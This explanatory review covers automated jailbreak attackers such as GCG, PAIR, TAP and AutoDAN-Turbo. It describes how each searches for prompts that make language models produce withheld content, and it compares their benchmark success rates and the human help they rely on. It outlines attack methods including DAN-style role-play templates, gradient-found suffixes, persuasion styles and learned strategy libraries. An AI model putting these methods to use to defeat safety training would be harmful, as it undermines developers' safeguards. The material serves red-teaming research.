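# Automated attackers that discover jailbreak strategies for language models

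## What an automated jailbreak attacker is, and what counts as human help

An automated jailbreak attacker is a system, built around a language model, that searches for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make another language model produce content its developer meant it to withhold. The system writes an attempt, reads the reply and a score, and writes another attempt, without a person stepping in. Most people who build these systems do so for red teaming, which means attacking a system on behalf of its owner or the public to find weaknesses before someone abuses them. *Red-TTT* (2026), which introduces one such attacker, describes automated red teaming as the standard way to find jailbreaks at scale.

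Language models learn from large amounts of internet text, some of it harmful, and without further training many of them will answer a harmful question as readily as any other. Developers therefore have people rate the model's answers and train it to give the kind they rate well, including refusals. Some refusals follow fixed rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor application developers can override, most of which prohibit conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, cause direct physical harm or break the law. Since this training sometimes fails, developers also add filters that screen both requests and answers. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this layering defence-in-depth. A jailbreak has to get past whatever training and filters are in place.

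Prompt injection is a related attack that makes a model follow instructions it should not trust, often ones an attacker has hidden in a web page or document. The result may be a leaked file or a deleted folder rather than harmful text. The same automated systems often look for both jailbreaks and prompt injections. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's system of the same name mainly to discover prompt injections, but it also looks for jailbreaks.

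Developers attack their own models because adversarial training, the main remedy for jailbreaks, requires specific examples of failure. The developer constructs attacks and trains the model to handle them properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the result as a "cat and mouse" game, in which developers patch the failures they have found and adversaries look for others. Wallace and colleagues report that models trained on a small set of attacks quickly overfit to the patterns in it and stay vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. They say the field turned to automation because human red teaming is expensive.

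### Jailbreaks written by hand

The first widely known jailbreaks were texts that ChatGPT users wrote and shared. In the most famous one, the user told the model to play a character called "Do Anything Now", or DAN, who had no rules to obey. A text like this is a human template, into which the user pastes a request before sending the whole text.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Most of the people who wrote them were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 posted only one. Twenty-eight accounts kept posting for more than 100 days, and the most active of them refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. The researchers grouped the prompts by similarity of wording and found 131 families, only 11 of which had nine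 or more members. Besides role-play like DAN's, the larger families used claims of special privileges, fictional worlds and false statements about what the model could know.

The best of these texts worked very well at the time. Shen and colleagues tested 55 of them on 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of the time on average, and 99.8% with the most effective text. The average somewhat overstates the templates' effect, because the questions included requests for legal advice and political lobbying material, and GPT-3.5 already answered 41% of the set with no jailbreak. Some templates even caused refusals. One gave the model a sexual persona, and the model then declined to write campaign emails because they were out of character, though it wrote them in full when asked without the template.

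A fixed text also becomes less effective as models change. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the texts fell below a 10% success rate. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, later tried ten of the most popular templates from one sharing site on newer models. The templates had an average success rate of 20% on GPT-3.5 and 3% on GPT-4. These figures are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones because the requests and scoring differed, but success rates clearly fell. Chao and colleagues add that such texts tend to repeat recognisable names like DAN, which a filter can look for.

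The idea behind a jailbreak can survive a patch that blocks its exact wording. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 jailbreak techniques for the research organisation FAR.AI, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and in most cases adapted what they found instead of copying it. They expected verbatim copies to do worse because companies patch widely circulated wordings, so they used public sources as a supply of mechanisms. A strategy, unlike a template, is a general way of framing a request (role-play, say) that can produce any number of prompts.

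### Jailbreaks found by computer search

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, took the writing away from people. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, leaves the harmful request as it stands and appends a string of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. The search looks for a string that makes the model likely to open its reply by agreeing, on the theory that a reply which begins with agreement usually carries on in the same way. If *x* is the request with its added string and *y* is a fixed agreeing phrase, GCG tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

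*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to that opening. Testing every possible single-token swap would take far too long, so GCG uses the model's gradients, which estimate how the loss would respond to a change at each position, to shortlist promising swaps. It computes the exact loss for a random batch from the shortlist, keeps the best swap and repeats the process. After several hundred rounds, the string usually looks like random characters.

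A single string tuned on 25 harmful requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B and 84% to Llama-2-7B, both small open models. More surprisingly, strings found on open models also transferred, meaning they worked on models not used in the search. Counting a request as a success if any one of several strings worked, they succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% to GPT-4, but only 2.1% to Claude 2.

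GCG doesn't rely on human writers, but it has other drawbacks. It needs the model's weights, which most companies don't release, so attacking a closed model depends on prompts developed on other models also working there. Chao and colleagues estimate that GCG takes around 256,000 queries, or 1.8 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, for each harmful request. Its output is also easy to detect. In their tests, a filter that rejects improbable text cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%. Developers also learn little from the gibberish it produces about which weakness it exploited.

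People also helped. Zou and colleagues borrowed the idea of making the model begin its reply with an agreeing phrase from the hand-jailbreaking community. When the strings still failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each of those requests, and nearly all of them then succeeded. The final success rate therefore reflects that researcher's work as well as the algorithm's.

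### The attacker loop

The systems that followed use a language model to write jailbreaks in readable prose, like those people write by hand. Chao and colleagues set out the pattern with PAIR, which often needed fewer than twenty queries to produce a jailbreak. An attacker model writes the attempts, a target model (with any filters around it) replies, and a judge scores the reply. The judge may be another language model, a simpler classifier or a person.

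Suppose a company gives a chatbot the password "marigold" and instructs it to tell nobody. The attacker first asks for the password outright. The target chatbot refuses, and the judge, which checks each reply for the secret, scores the reply 1 out of 10. The attacker receives its own message, the refusal and the score, then proposes a guessing game. The target still withholds the word but mentions that it names a flower, and the judge scores this reply 5. The attacker builds its third message around flowers, the target confirms the word, and the judge gives a 10 and ends the run. A person chose the goal and started the program, but did nothing after that.

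The attacker in this example had only black-box access, meaning it saw the target's replies but none of its internal values. It used three messages, so the run would have counted as a failure under a query budget of two, where the budget is the most messages the attacker may send for one request. The limit therefore affects the field's usual measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of test requests for which at least one attempt succeeds within a stated number of attempts. The rate means little when that number is missing. The password case is also unusually easy to judge, because the judge only has to look for one word. With a real harmful request, a person or program must decide whether a reply gives actual help, and judges sometimes count useless replies as successes and sometimes miss helpful ones.

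This loop differs from other uses of a language model in attacks because the attacker reads the target's replies. *SoK* (2026), a survey that sorts jailbreak methods into seven types, groups together all attacks in which a language model creates, paraphrases or refines the prompts. Timm and colleagues use a narrower category, calling an attack dynamic when it queries the target repeatedly and adapts to its replies. Under their definition, a model that rewrites a prompt once without seeing the target's reply is still carrying out a static attack.

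There is some direct evidence that feedback helps the attacker. Wallace and colleagues gave one attacker model the same number of queries either as separate tries or as a sequence in which it could read each result before writing the next query. As in the password game, the attacker had to make a target break an instruction from its developer. The sequence succeeded more often, especially with larger numbers of queries. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) argues for testing with an attacker that iterates because single prompts that succeed outright have become rarer as models improve, while adversaries who work against a model's refusals remain a credible threat.

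*Red-TTT* describes two main ways developers have strengthened the loop. Some make the attacker search more during the attack, by drawing more samples, rewriting them or branching into a tree of variants. Others train a better attacker beforehand, with reinforcement learning that rewards successful attacks. *Red-TTT* keeps training the attacker during an attack, updating its weights with what it learns about that particular target.

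### Where human knowledge gets in

Papers often describe these systems as working without human templates or without a human in the loop. Both descriptions can be true of a system that has had a good deal of human help. People can help such a system in at least six ways.

- Ready-made texts. The system starts from jailbreaks that people wrote, and fills them in, mutates them or combines them. This is the route that "no templates" normally rules out. The 67 techniques of Timm and colleagues sit near its edge, since people found the ideas in public sources and then rebuilt them as general-purpose parts.
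- Strategy names in the attacker's instructions. PAIR's attacker receives one of three sets of instructions, built around role-play, logical appeal and endorsement by an authority. It writes every prompt itself, but a person has told it which kind of prompt to write.
- Worked examples. The same instructions show the attacker sample attempts, with explanations of why they might succeed. When Chao and colleagues removed the examples, success against Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%, and the prompts struck them as more direct and less creative.
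- A seeded library. Some systems, AutoDAN-Turbo among them, store strategies for reuse, and such a library can start out empty or full. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own attack program, beginning from nine techniques already in place.
- Human-written scoring rules. An attacker moves towards whatever its judge rewards, so the person who writes the rule shapes the search. *AutoRISE* gives three judge models from different companies one shared rubric, with a yes-or-no verdict and a severity score from 0 to 5. The rule for GCG was much cruder. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reprints it: a list of about thirty phrases, mostly apologies and refusals, whose absence from a reply counted as success. "Hello!" was on the list.
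- Jailbreak writing in the attacker's training data. Most of the texts that Shen and colleagues gathered were on public websites by the end of 2023, and a large research literature has since described and classified them. An attacker model trained on later web text has very probably read some of this.

Some of these routes are easier to close than others. A researcher can delete the worked examples and measure the loss, as Chao and colleagues did, or start with an empty library. The attacker can't improve without some scoring rule, but a rule that only defines success provides less human help than one that awards points for a particular style of attack.

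Training data is the hardest form of human help to exclude. Nobody can remove what a finished model learned from jailbreak forums, and outsiders seldom know what its training data included. Learning by trial and error does not remove the problem either. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red by having it compete against defending models, but they started with an existing reasoning model. So a system with no templates, no named strategies and an empty library may still have taken its best idea from a Reddit post in its training data.

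### Two questions about these systems

One question is whether automated attackers discover new strategies or recombine ones people already knew. An attack can be new to different degrees. Any language model can reword an old strategy. Combining known strategies in an unfamiliar way is a larger step, and may be enough to defeat a filter. Framing requests in a way no person had described before would be a larger step still, and it is the hardest to establish because someone has to search the record of human strategies and fail to find it. The six routes matter here because the strategy may have come from a person. If someone wrote "role-play" into the attacker's instructions, a successful role-play prompt is evidence that the attacker can carry out that strategy, but not that it can discover one.

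The other question is how these systems compare with human red teamers on success and diversity. Human judgement can help a great deal even when the available techniques are the same. Timm and colleagues combined their 67 techniques in two ways, 1,000 times at random and 500 times under expert guidance. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas of serious harm. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations and 385 of the 500 expert ones met that standard. Both kinds did well in the same areas, so the experts mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively. However, random search doesn't use the model's replies, so this comparison measures how much expertise improves on chance. An attacker loop, which does use the replies, should also do better than chance.

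Attackers need to be compared separately on diversity because one can score well by relying on a single trick, a narrowing that researchers call mode collapse. Training a model against a thousand versions of one attack prepares it only for that attack, which is why Wallace and colleagues list variety, even for the same goal, among the requirements for a good automated attacker.

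## Benchmark tests of attackers that refine one prompt at a time

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) is the simplest form of the attacker loop. Researchers have extended it, used it as a baseline for newer attackers, and run it against frontier models as late as 2026.

### How PAIR works

A PAIR run begins with an objective, a sentence stating what the attacker should get the target to produce. The program puts this sentence into the attacker's instructions. After each failed attempt, it adds the prompt, the target's reply and the judge's score to the attacker's conversation.

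PAIR's attacker can see all its earlier failed attempts, but the target receives each prompt as the start of a new conversation and can't tell that it was just asked for the same thing in other words. PAIR therefore searches for a single prompt that works on its own, rather than a dialogue that gradually leads the target to comply.

Before each new prompt, the attacker must write a few sentences on why the last attempt fell short and what to change. This self-assessment uses chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Doing so often improves the answer, and it also lets people follow the search.

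Chao and colleagues compared six judges and chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta that rarely classified a harmless reply as a jailbreak. A run stops when the judge classifies a reply as a jailbreak or the attacker runs out of attempts.

Chao and colleagues call one such conversation a stream. PAIR runs *N* streams side by side with at most *K* attempts in each, so it sends the target at most *N* × *K* queries per request. A larger *K* gives the attacker more chances to learn from the target's replies, while a larger *N* gives it more fresh starts. In streams of up to 12 attempts, jailbreaks were most likely to come on the first or second. Beyond 50 attempts, performance fell because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. Chao and colleagues therefore chose 30 streams of three attempts, or at most 90 queries. PAIR is known for refinement, but it also depends heavily on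 fresh starts, since the attacker writes up to 30 of its 90 prompts before seeing any reply and can react to feedback only twice in each stream.

### PAIR's results

The main test used JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 requests, with ten in each of ten categories such as physical harm and disinformation. Mixtral, an open model, wrote the jailbreak attempts. Newer models have since replaced all seven target models, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

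| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: queries per success | GCG: success | Ten human templates: average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | – | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | – | 3% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | – | 17% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | – | 0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – | 0% |

GCG, the gradient search, has no results for the closed models because it needs a model's weights.

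The query column averages only over requests where PAIR succeeded, so it leaves out the queries spent on failures. If each of the 52 failures on GPT-4 used the full 90 queries, PAIR needed about 121 queries per success rather than 24. That is still far fewer than GCG's roughly 256,000 per request. Against Vicuna, an average run took 34 seconds and cost less than three cents.

Chao and colleagues warn that the comparison with human templates isn't quite fair, because PAIR and GCG are automated, while people wrote the templates and the researchers picked the ten most successful ones from a sharing site. Picking the most successful templates raises their score, but the scoring method favours PAIR. The table averages the templates' separate success rates, whereas PAIR counts as succeeding on a request if any of up to 90 attempts works. A person who tried all ten templates in turn would do at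 least as well as the best one. The gap on GPT-4, 48% for PAIR against 3% for the templates, therefore doesn't measure how far PAIR outdid a determined human.

Many of PAIR's prompts also worked on models other than the one they were written for. Of those that succeeded against GPT-4, 65% worked on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini, but only 2% on Claude Instant and none on Claude 2.1. Chao and colleagues attribute the transfer to the prompts being ordinary meaningful text, which exploits weaknesses that models share because they learn from similar data.

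For the same reason, the filter that rejects improbable text cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna only from 88% to 81%, though it had nearly disabled GCG on that model. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt, cut PAIR's success rate to 39%. Both tests reused prompts found on the undefended model, so an attacker that could see the defended model's replies might have done better.

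### What the attacker model and its instructions contribute

In an ablation that swapped the attacker model, PAIR succeeded against Vicuna on 88% of requests with Mixtral, 78% with Vicuna and 69% with GPT-3.5, which is by far the largest of the three models. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training hindered it as an attacker. Open models also made it easier to enforce the output format, because the researchers could write the first characters of each answer.

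Removing the worked examples from the instructions lowered success from 93% to 76%, while removing the self-assessment lowered it only to 87%. The second drop may mean very little, because the unmodified system scored 93% in this experiment and 88% in the main one, with the same attacker and target and what looks like the same set-up.

PAIR divides its streams among three persuasion styles: role-play, logical appeal and endorsement by an authority. Chao and colleagues took these styles and some of the worked examples from research that used human persuasion techniques to jailbreak language models. PAIR therefore depends on human strategies, even though it needs no human templates.

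It isn't clear which of the three styles works best. In the original tests, role-play alone produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna, and authority endorsement was typically the weakest. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) got the opposite ranking when they ran each style separately on 100 requests against two small open targets, using a different attacker model and a single stream of up to three attempts.

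| Instructions | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 53% | 61% |
| Logical appeal | 55% | 64% |
| Authority endorsement | 69% | 75% |
| At least one of the three | 88% | 93% |

The styles succeeded on partly different requests, so a tester who reports only the best style misses many weaknesses. But some of the gain in the last row comes from having nine attempts instead of three.

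The same experiment allows a fairer comparison at three queries per request. On Mistral-7B, one attempt in each style succeeded on 48% of requests, a lower rate than three successive attempts in any single style. On Qwen3-0.6B, it succeeded on 66%, which beat role-play and logical appeal but not authority endorsement. With so few queries, following up on a refusal worked at least as well as switching styles on Mistral-7B and about as well on Qwen3-0.6B.

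### Searching a tree of attempts

In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) tested a version of PAIR that gave every stream the same instructions and found two weaknesses. Many of the opening prompts followed nearly identical strategies, an early sign of the mode collapse that later researchers worried about. Worse, most of the attacker's prompts were off topic, meaning they no longer asked for what the objective required. An attacker with an off-topic prompt in its history was also more likely to write another.

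In each round of Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker model writes several variations of each current prompt. A second language model, the evaluator, discards the variations that are off topic before the target sees them. For example, if the objective is to learn how to cut down a stop sign, it discards a prompt about repairing a fallen one. The program sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10. The run ends if a reply scores 10. Otherwise, the program keeps the highest-scoring attempts, each with its own conversation history, and starts another round from them.

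Three numbers set the size of the tree: the branching factor *b* (variations per prompt), the width *w* (attempts kept after a round) and the depth *d* (rounds). Counting rounds from *i* = 0, round *i* sends at most this many queries:

*b* × min(*b*^*i*, *w*)

A small tree with *b* = 3, *w* = 4 and *d* = 3 sends at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 queries. The first round produces three prompts, and the program keeps them all. The second produces nine, of which it keeps the best four, and the third produces twelve. If the evaluator discards two off-topic prompts in the second round and three in the third, the total falls to 19, and an early success lowers it further. With a branching factor of one and no pruning, the tree becomes a single PAIR stream.

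Mehrotra and colleagues used a much larger tree, with *b* = 4, *w* = 10 and *d* = 10, and reported a maximum of 400 queries. They compared it with PAIR on 50 harmful requests, using Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator for both methods. Because GPT-4 also judged which runs succeeded, the researchers labelled the replies themselves too, without knowing which method had produced them.

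| Target | GPT-4 as judge: TAP / PAIR | Human labels: TAP / PAIR | Mean queries: TAP / PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% / 94% | 84% / 82% | 11.8 / 14.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 66.4 / 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% / 56% | 80% / 68% | 23.1 / 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% / 60% | 74% / 60% | 28.8 / 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% / 44% | 76% / 58% | 22.5 / 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% / 78% | 88% / 62% | 16.2 / 40.3 |
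| PaLM 2 | 98% / 86% | 70% / 62% | 16.2 / 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% / 81% | 76% / 62% | 12.4 / 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% / 24% | 42% / 22% | 116.2 / 55.0 |

TAP beat PAIR on every target under both methods of scoring, and it used fewer queries on most of them. The query averages include failed runs, unlike the ones Chao and colleagues reported. TAP's lead is often smaller under the human labels, falling from 30 points to 14 on GPT-4 and from 40 to 18 on GPT-4 Turbo. The test used only 50 requests, so each point equals half a request, and the small differences on Vicuna and Llama-2 may be due to chance.

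The two methods also had different query limits. TAP could make up to 400 queries per request, while PAIR's limit was evidently 60, since it averaged exactly 60 on Llama-2, where it failed on every request. The difference probably mattered little on GPT-4o, where TAP needed only 16 queries on average. It may explain much of the gap on Claude 3 Opus, where TAP averaged 116 queries, nearly twice PAIR's limit.

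TAP also outperformed PAIR on 123 new requests, succeeding on 85% of them against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 52% for PAIR. A language model generated these requests as variants of the original 50, and the researchers screened them. They created the new set after the first experiments had finished, so that it could not influence TAP's design.

### What branching and pruning add

Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP worked better when it branched from existing lines of attack than when it started many separate ones. With branching, it succeeded on 84% of requests, using 22.5 queries on average. Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the version without branching up to 40 times per request to make up for its fewer attempts, but it succeeded on only 48% of requests and used 33.1 queries on average.

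Without the off-topic check, success fell to 72% even though the average number of queries rose to 55.4. This can happen because the program keeps only ten attempts after each round, and off-topic prompts can fill all ten places, leaving no on-topic prompts to refine.

Ranking attempts by score seems to have contributed much less. When the evaluator answered only yes or no instead of giving a score from 1 to 10, success rose slightly to 86%. A yes ends the run, so all surviving attempts have the same score and the program chooses among them arbitrarily. TAP's advantage on this target appears to have come from branching and staying on topic, not from identifying the most promising failed attempts.

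The evaluator still has to tell successful jailbreaks from failed ones. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as the evaluator, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. GPT-3.5 kept mistaking failures for jailbreaks, so TAP stopped too early, after about four queries.

TAP's attacker used PAIR's earlier instructions, but Mehrotra and colleagues also tried a shorter version without the detailed human-written examples. Success on GPT-4 Turbo fell only from 84% to 82%, though the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 35. The tree search may have made up for the weaker instructions by trying more prompts. The shorter version still advised the attacker to disguise sensitive words and use role-play, so the experiment did not test whether the attacker needs to be given strategies.

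### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The researchers who build an attack usually also choose the requests, settings and rival methods for its first test. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, tested 17 attacks under common conditions, using nine models and 160 questions from 16 categories of prohibited use. It allowed methods that work by revision up to 50 changes to a prompt. In these tests TAP lost its large lead over PAIR, averaging 65% to PAIR's 64%.

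Those averages look unimpressive beside the 42% of questions that the models answered with no attack at all. Many of the questions covered topics, such as political campaigning, that companies' policies restrict but models readily discuss. On Llama 3.1, one of the most resistant targets, the overall rates were similar, at 41% for PAIR, 43% for TAP and 39% for plain questions, but the effects of the attacks varied widely by category. On questions about illegal activities, the rate rose from zero to 50% with PAIR and 17% with TAP. On political questions, it fell from 90% to 70% with PAIR and 80% with TAP, presumably because the rewriting made harmless requests look suspicious or lost the original question. Each category had only ten questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but averaging over all 16 categories clearly hid real successes on the requests that matter most.

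The best of the three human-written templates that Chu and colleagues tested succeeded 62% of the time on average, about the same as PAIR. But it succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-3.5 and never on Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, whereas PAIR's success rate ranged from 41% to 92% across all nine models. The strongest of the 17 attacks, LAA, averaged 87%. It starts with a human-written text and automatically searches for improvements to it.

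Filters reversed that ranking. Chu and colleagues tested eight defences separately and then together. One small classifier, Prompt Guard, alone reduced the success rates of the three human templates and LAA to zero, while PAIR's fell by only eight points and TAP's by six. With all eight defences in place, PAIR succeeded on 16% of questions and TAP on 19%. DrAttack, which disguises requests with harmless-looking synonyms and also doesn't start from existing jailbreaks, did best at 36%. Chu and colleagues explain that prompts derived from a few fixed texts resemble one another and are easy to recognise. Some of the remaining successes may be on questions that the models would have answered anyway, but the templates scored zero on the same questions. PAIR and TAP therefore did better than the templates in practice because their wording varied, which they can achieve without any new strategy.

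Whether PAIR or TAP is better seems to depend on the test. On *LJ-Bench* (2026), a set of requests based on United States criminal law, PAIR clearly outperformed TAP against two small open models. On Gemma-2B, TAP's harmfulness scores stayed close to those of plain requests in most crime categories, while PAIR's were high in all of them. Mehrotra and colleagues found the opposite, so TAP's early lead does not show that it is better in general.

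A target's capability also affects how often these attacks succeed, because a model must be able to follow an elaborate plain-language request to be misled by it. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes using TAP and a similar loop for prompt injection. Both succeeded less often against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite than against the larger Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google attributes this to the smaller model's lower capability, not to stronger defences.

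Success rates on frontier models were much lower by 2026. The red-team study of Anthropic's models mentioned earlier, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), used 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed. TAP, with the small tree size described above, succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. PAIR, with up to 96 queries per request, reached 7.7% on Opus 4.8 and 4.7% on Fable 5, although those runs covered only part of the request set. Fixed disguises and templates succeeded on less than 0.2% of attempts.

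These numbers are not directly comparable to the 84% that TAP earlier achieved on GPT-4 Turbo, because the requests, the attack tree and the judging standard all changed. Some of the resistance also came from empty replies, which Fable 5 returned to 44% of the prompts in the study's main comparison. Among TAP prompts that got an answer, the success rates were 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1.

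False positives from its scorer probably lowered PAIR's success rate. The five judges rejected about 85% of the successes that the scorer had reported against Opus 4.8, compared with 46% for TAP. PAIR stops when its scorer reports a success, so many of those runs may have ended before using all their attempts. The same problem ruined TAP's results when GPT-3.5 was its evaluator.

As in the first PAIR experiments, successes came early. More than half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models occurred in the first round, before the attacker had seen any reply. Franco also tried a method that needs much less computation. It rewrites each request once using a known human persuasion technique and never reads the target's answer. This method succeeded on only 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 and 3.0% to Opus 4.8, far below TAP. Against Fable 5.1 it reached 7.6%, nearly level with TAP's 8.8%. Fable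 5.1 faced a newer attacker model than the other two, so the change between Fable versions may not be due entirely to the target.

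## Benchmark tests of attackers that build a library of strategies

PAIR and TAP carry nothing over from one request to the next. If an attacker needs 40 attempts to find a framing that works on a target, it may need another 40 to find it again for the next request. An attacker with a strategy library avoids this repeated work by recording what worked and looking it up when a later request meets a similar refusal. The library may also let the attacker succeed on requests where it would otherwise fail, because it can combine stored strategies or rule out those that have already failed.

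Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) built *AutoDAN-Turbo*, an early system of this kind that is widely used for comparison. They describe it as discovering strategies from scratch, without human intervention. Most later systems instead begin with strategies that people have already published.

### How AutoDAN-Turbo builds its library

AutoDAN-Turbo adds a fourth language model, a summariser, to the usual attacker, target and judge. The summariser compares two attempts, identifies why one did better, and names the difference. In the main experiments, one model served as both attacker and summariser, while the small open model Gemma-7B scored the replies from 1 to 10 in half-point steps.

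The program first runs a warm-up on 50 requests with an empty library. The attacker may use any approach, and it keeps trying until a reply scores above 8.5 or it has made 150 attempts. The program logs every prompt, reply and score. It then draws random pairs of attempts at the same request, and the summariser compares the two attempts if their scores differ.

Liu and colleagues define a strategy as text that, "when added, leads to a higher jailbreak score". Under this definition, a strategy does not have to be new or even recognisable as a technique. Any increase in the score counts, so a rise from 1 to 1.5 can produce an entry, and so can random fluctuation in the judge's scoring.

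The quality of the library therefore depends on the judge and the summariser. Liu and colleagues checked both against five people outside their team, using multiple-choice questions. On a measure where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, Gemma-7B reached 0.85 for scores and 0.81 for strategy names, while the larger Llama-2-70B reached only 0.29 and 0.63. The test of strategy names had only 20 cases.

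Each library entry contains the strategy's name, a one-sentence definition, an example prompt and the gain in score. The summariser receives the names and definitions already in the library, and returns an existing entry if the better prompt used one of those strategies.

The program files each entry under an embedding of the target's reply to the weaker prompt. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so similar texts have similar lists. The idea is that a strategy that overcame one refusal may also overcome a similar one, even if the requests are unrelated.

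After the warm-up, the program makes five passes through HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, again with up to 150 attempts at each. It now compares each attempt with the one before it instead of drawing random pairs. It also starts to use the library. After a failed attempt, it finds the 2*k* entries whose stored replies are most similar to the latest reply and keeps the *k* with the largest gains. The attacker's next instructions depend on the best gain among them.

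- Above 5 points: use this strategy alone.
- Between 2 and 5 points: use the strategies in this range, and combine or develop them.
- Below 2 points: avoid all the retrieved strategies and find a different one.
- Nothing retrieved: use any approach.

During the final test the program stops adding entries and only retrieves them.

### One cycle with invented scores

Suppose *k* is 2 and the attacker is working on request X. The target hasn't replied yet, so the attacker has no reply to look up in its library and writes the first prompt without a stored strategy. The target politely refuses and suggests a safer topic, and the judge scores this reply 1.5.

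The program embeds the refusal and retrieves the four entries filed under the most similar replies. Strategies A, B, C and D have gains of 3, 6, 0.5 and 1, so the program keeps A and B. B's gain exceeds 5, so the attacker must use B alone. The attacker's second prompt gets a vague partial answer, which scores 5.5.

The score has risen by 4 points, so the summariser compares the two prompts. It finds that the attacker applied B and also added something that no entry describes. The program stores the addition as strategy E, with a gain of 4, under the embedding of the polite refusal.

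The program now looks up the vague answer, which resembles different stored replies than the first answer did. The best two of the four new entries have gains of 3.5 and 2.5, and the attacker combines their strategies. Its third prompt scores 9, and the program moves on to the next request. If the best gain had been 1.5, the attacker would have had to avoid all the retrieved strategies and look for another.

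This procedure filters by similarity first, so it skips a strategy with a large gain if that strategy worked against a very different kind of reply. Retrieving 2*k* entries before choosing *k* also keeps the program from relying on the most similar entry when that entry helped little.

### AutoDAN-Turbo's results

The table gives success rates on HarmBench with Llama-3-70B as the attacker. Rainbow Teaming, the runner-up, generates prompts from eight strategies that people chose in advance. All the target models are now several generations old.

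| Target | PAIR | TAP | Rainbow Teaming | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.8% | 8.3% | 19.8% | 34.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 18.4% | 15.2% | 24.2% | 35.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 6.9% | 8.4% | 20.3% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.6% | 22.2% | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 21.5% | 24.4% | 24.4% | 67.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 30.3% | 36.3% | 38.2% | 62.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 43.0% | 57.4% | 59.3% | 64.0% |
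| GPT-4-1106-turbo | 31.6% | 35.8% | 51.7% | 88.5% |
| Average | 22.8% | 26.0% | 33.1% | 57.7% |

The "74.3% higher" success rate in AutoDAN-Turbo's abstract is a relative figure. Its lead over Rainbow Teaming averaged 24.6 percentage points, ranging from less than 5 points on Gemini Pro to 43 on Llama-3-70B. The strategy library didn't help much against the most resistant models of the time. With Gemma-7B as the attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 3.0% of requests to Claude 2 and 1.6% to Claude 2.1, compared with 4.8% and 2.8% for PAIR.

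On a second measure, which rates how specific and convincing the harmful answers are from 0 to 1, AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 0.25 and Rainbow Teaming 0.13. So AutoDAN-Turbo got better answers than its rivals, but many of its answers still can't have been of much use.

The test also reused the 400 requests that the system had just worked through five times, so the library could already contain a successful example for the request being tested. Liu and colleagues therefore tried their libraries on requests from other datasets, and success fell by less than 4%. This result is better evidence that the strategies are reusable than the headline results are.

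### Whether a library works on other models

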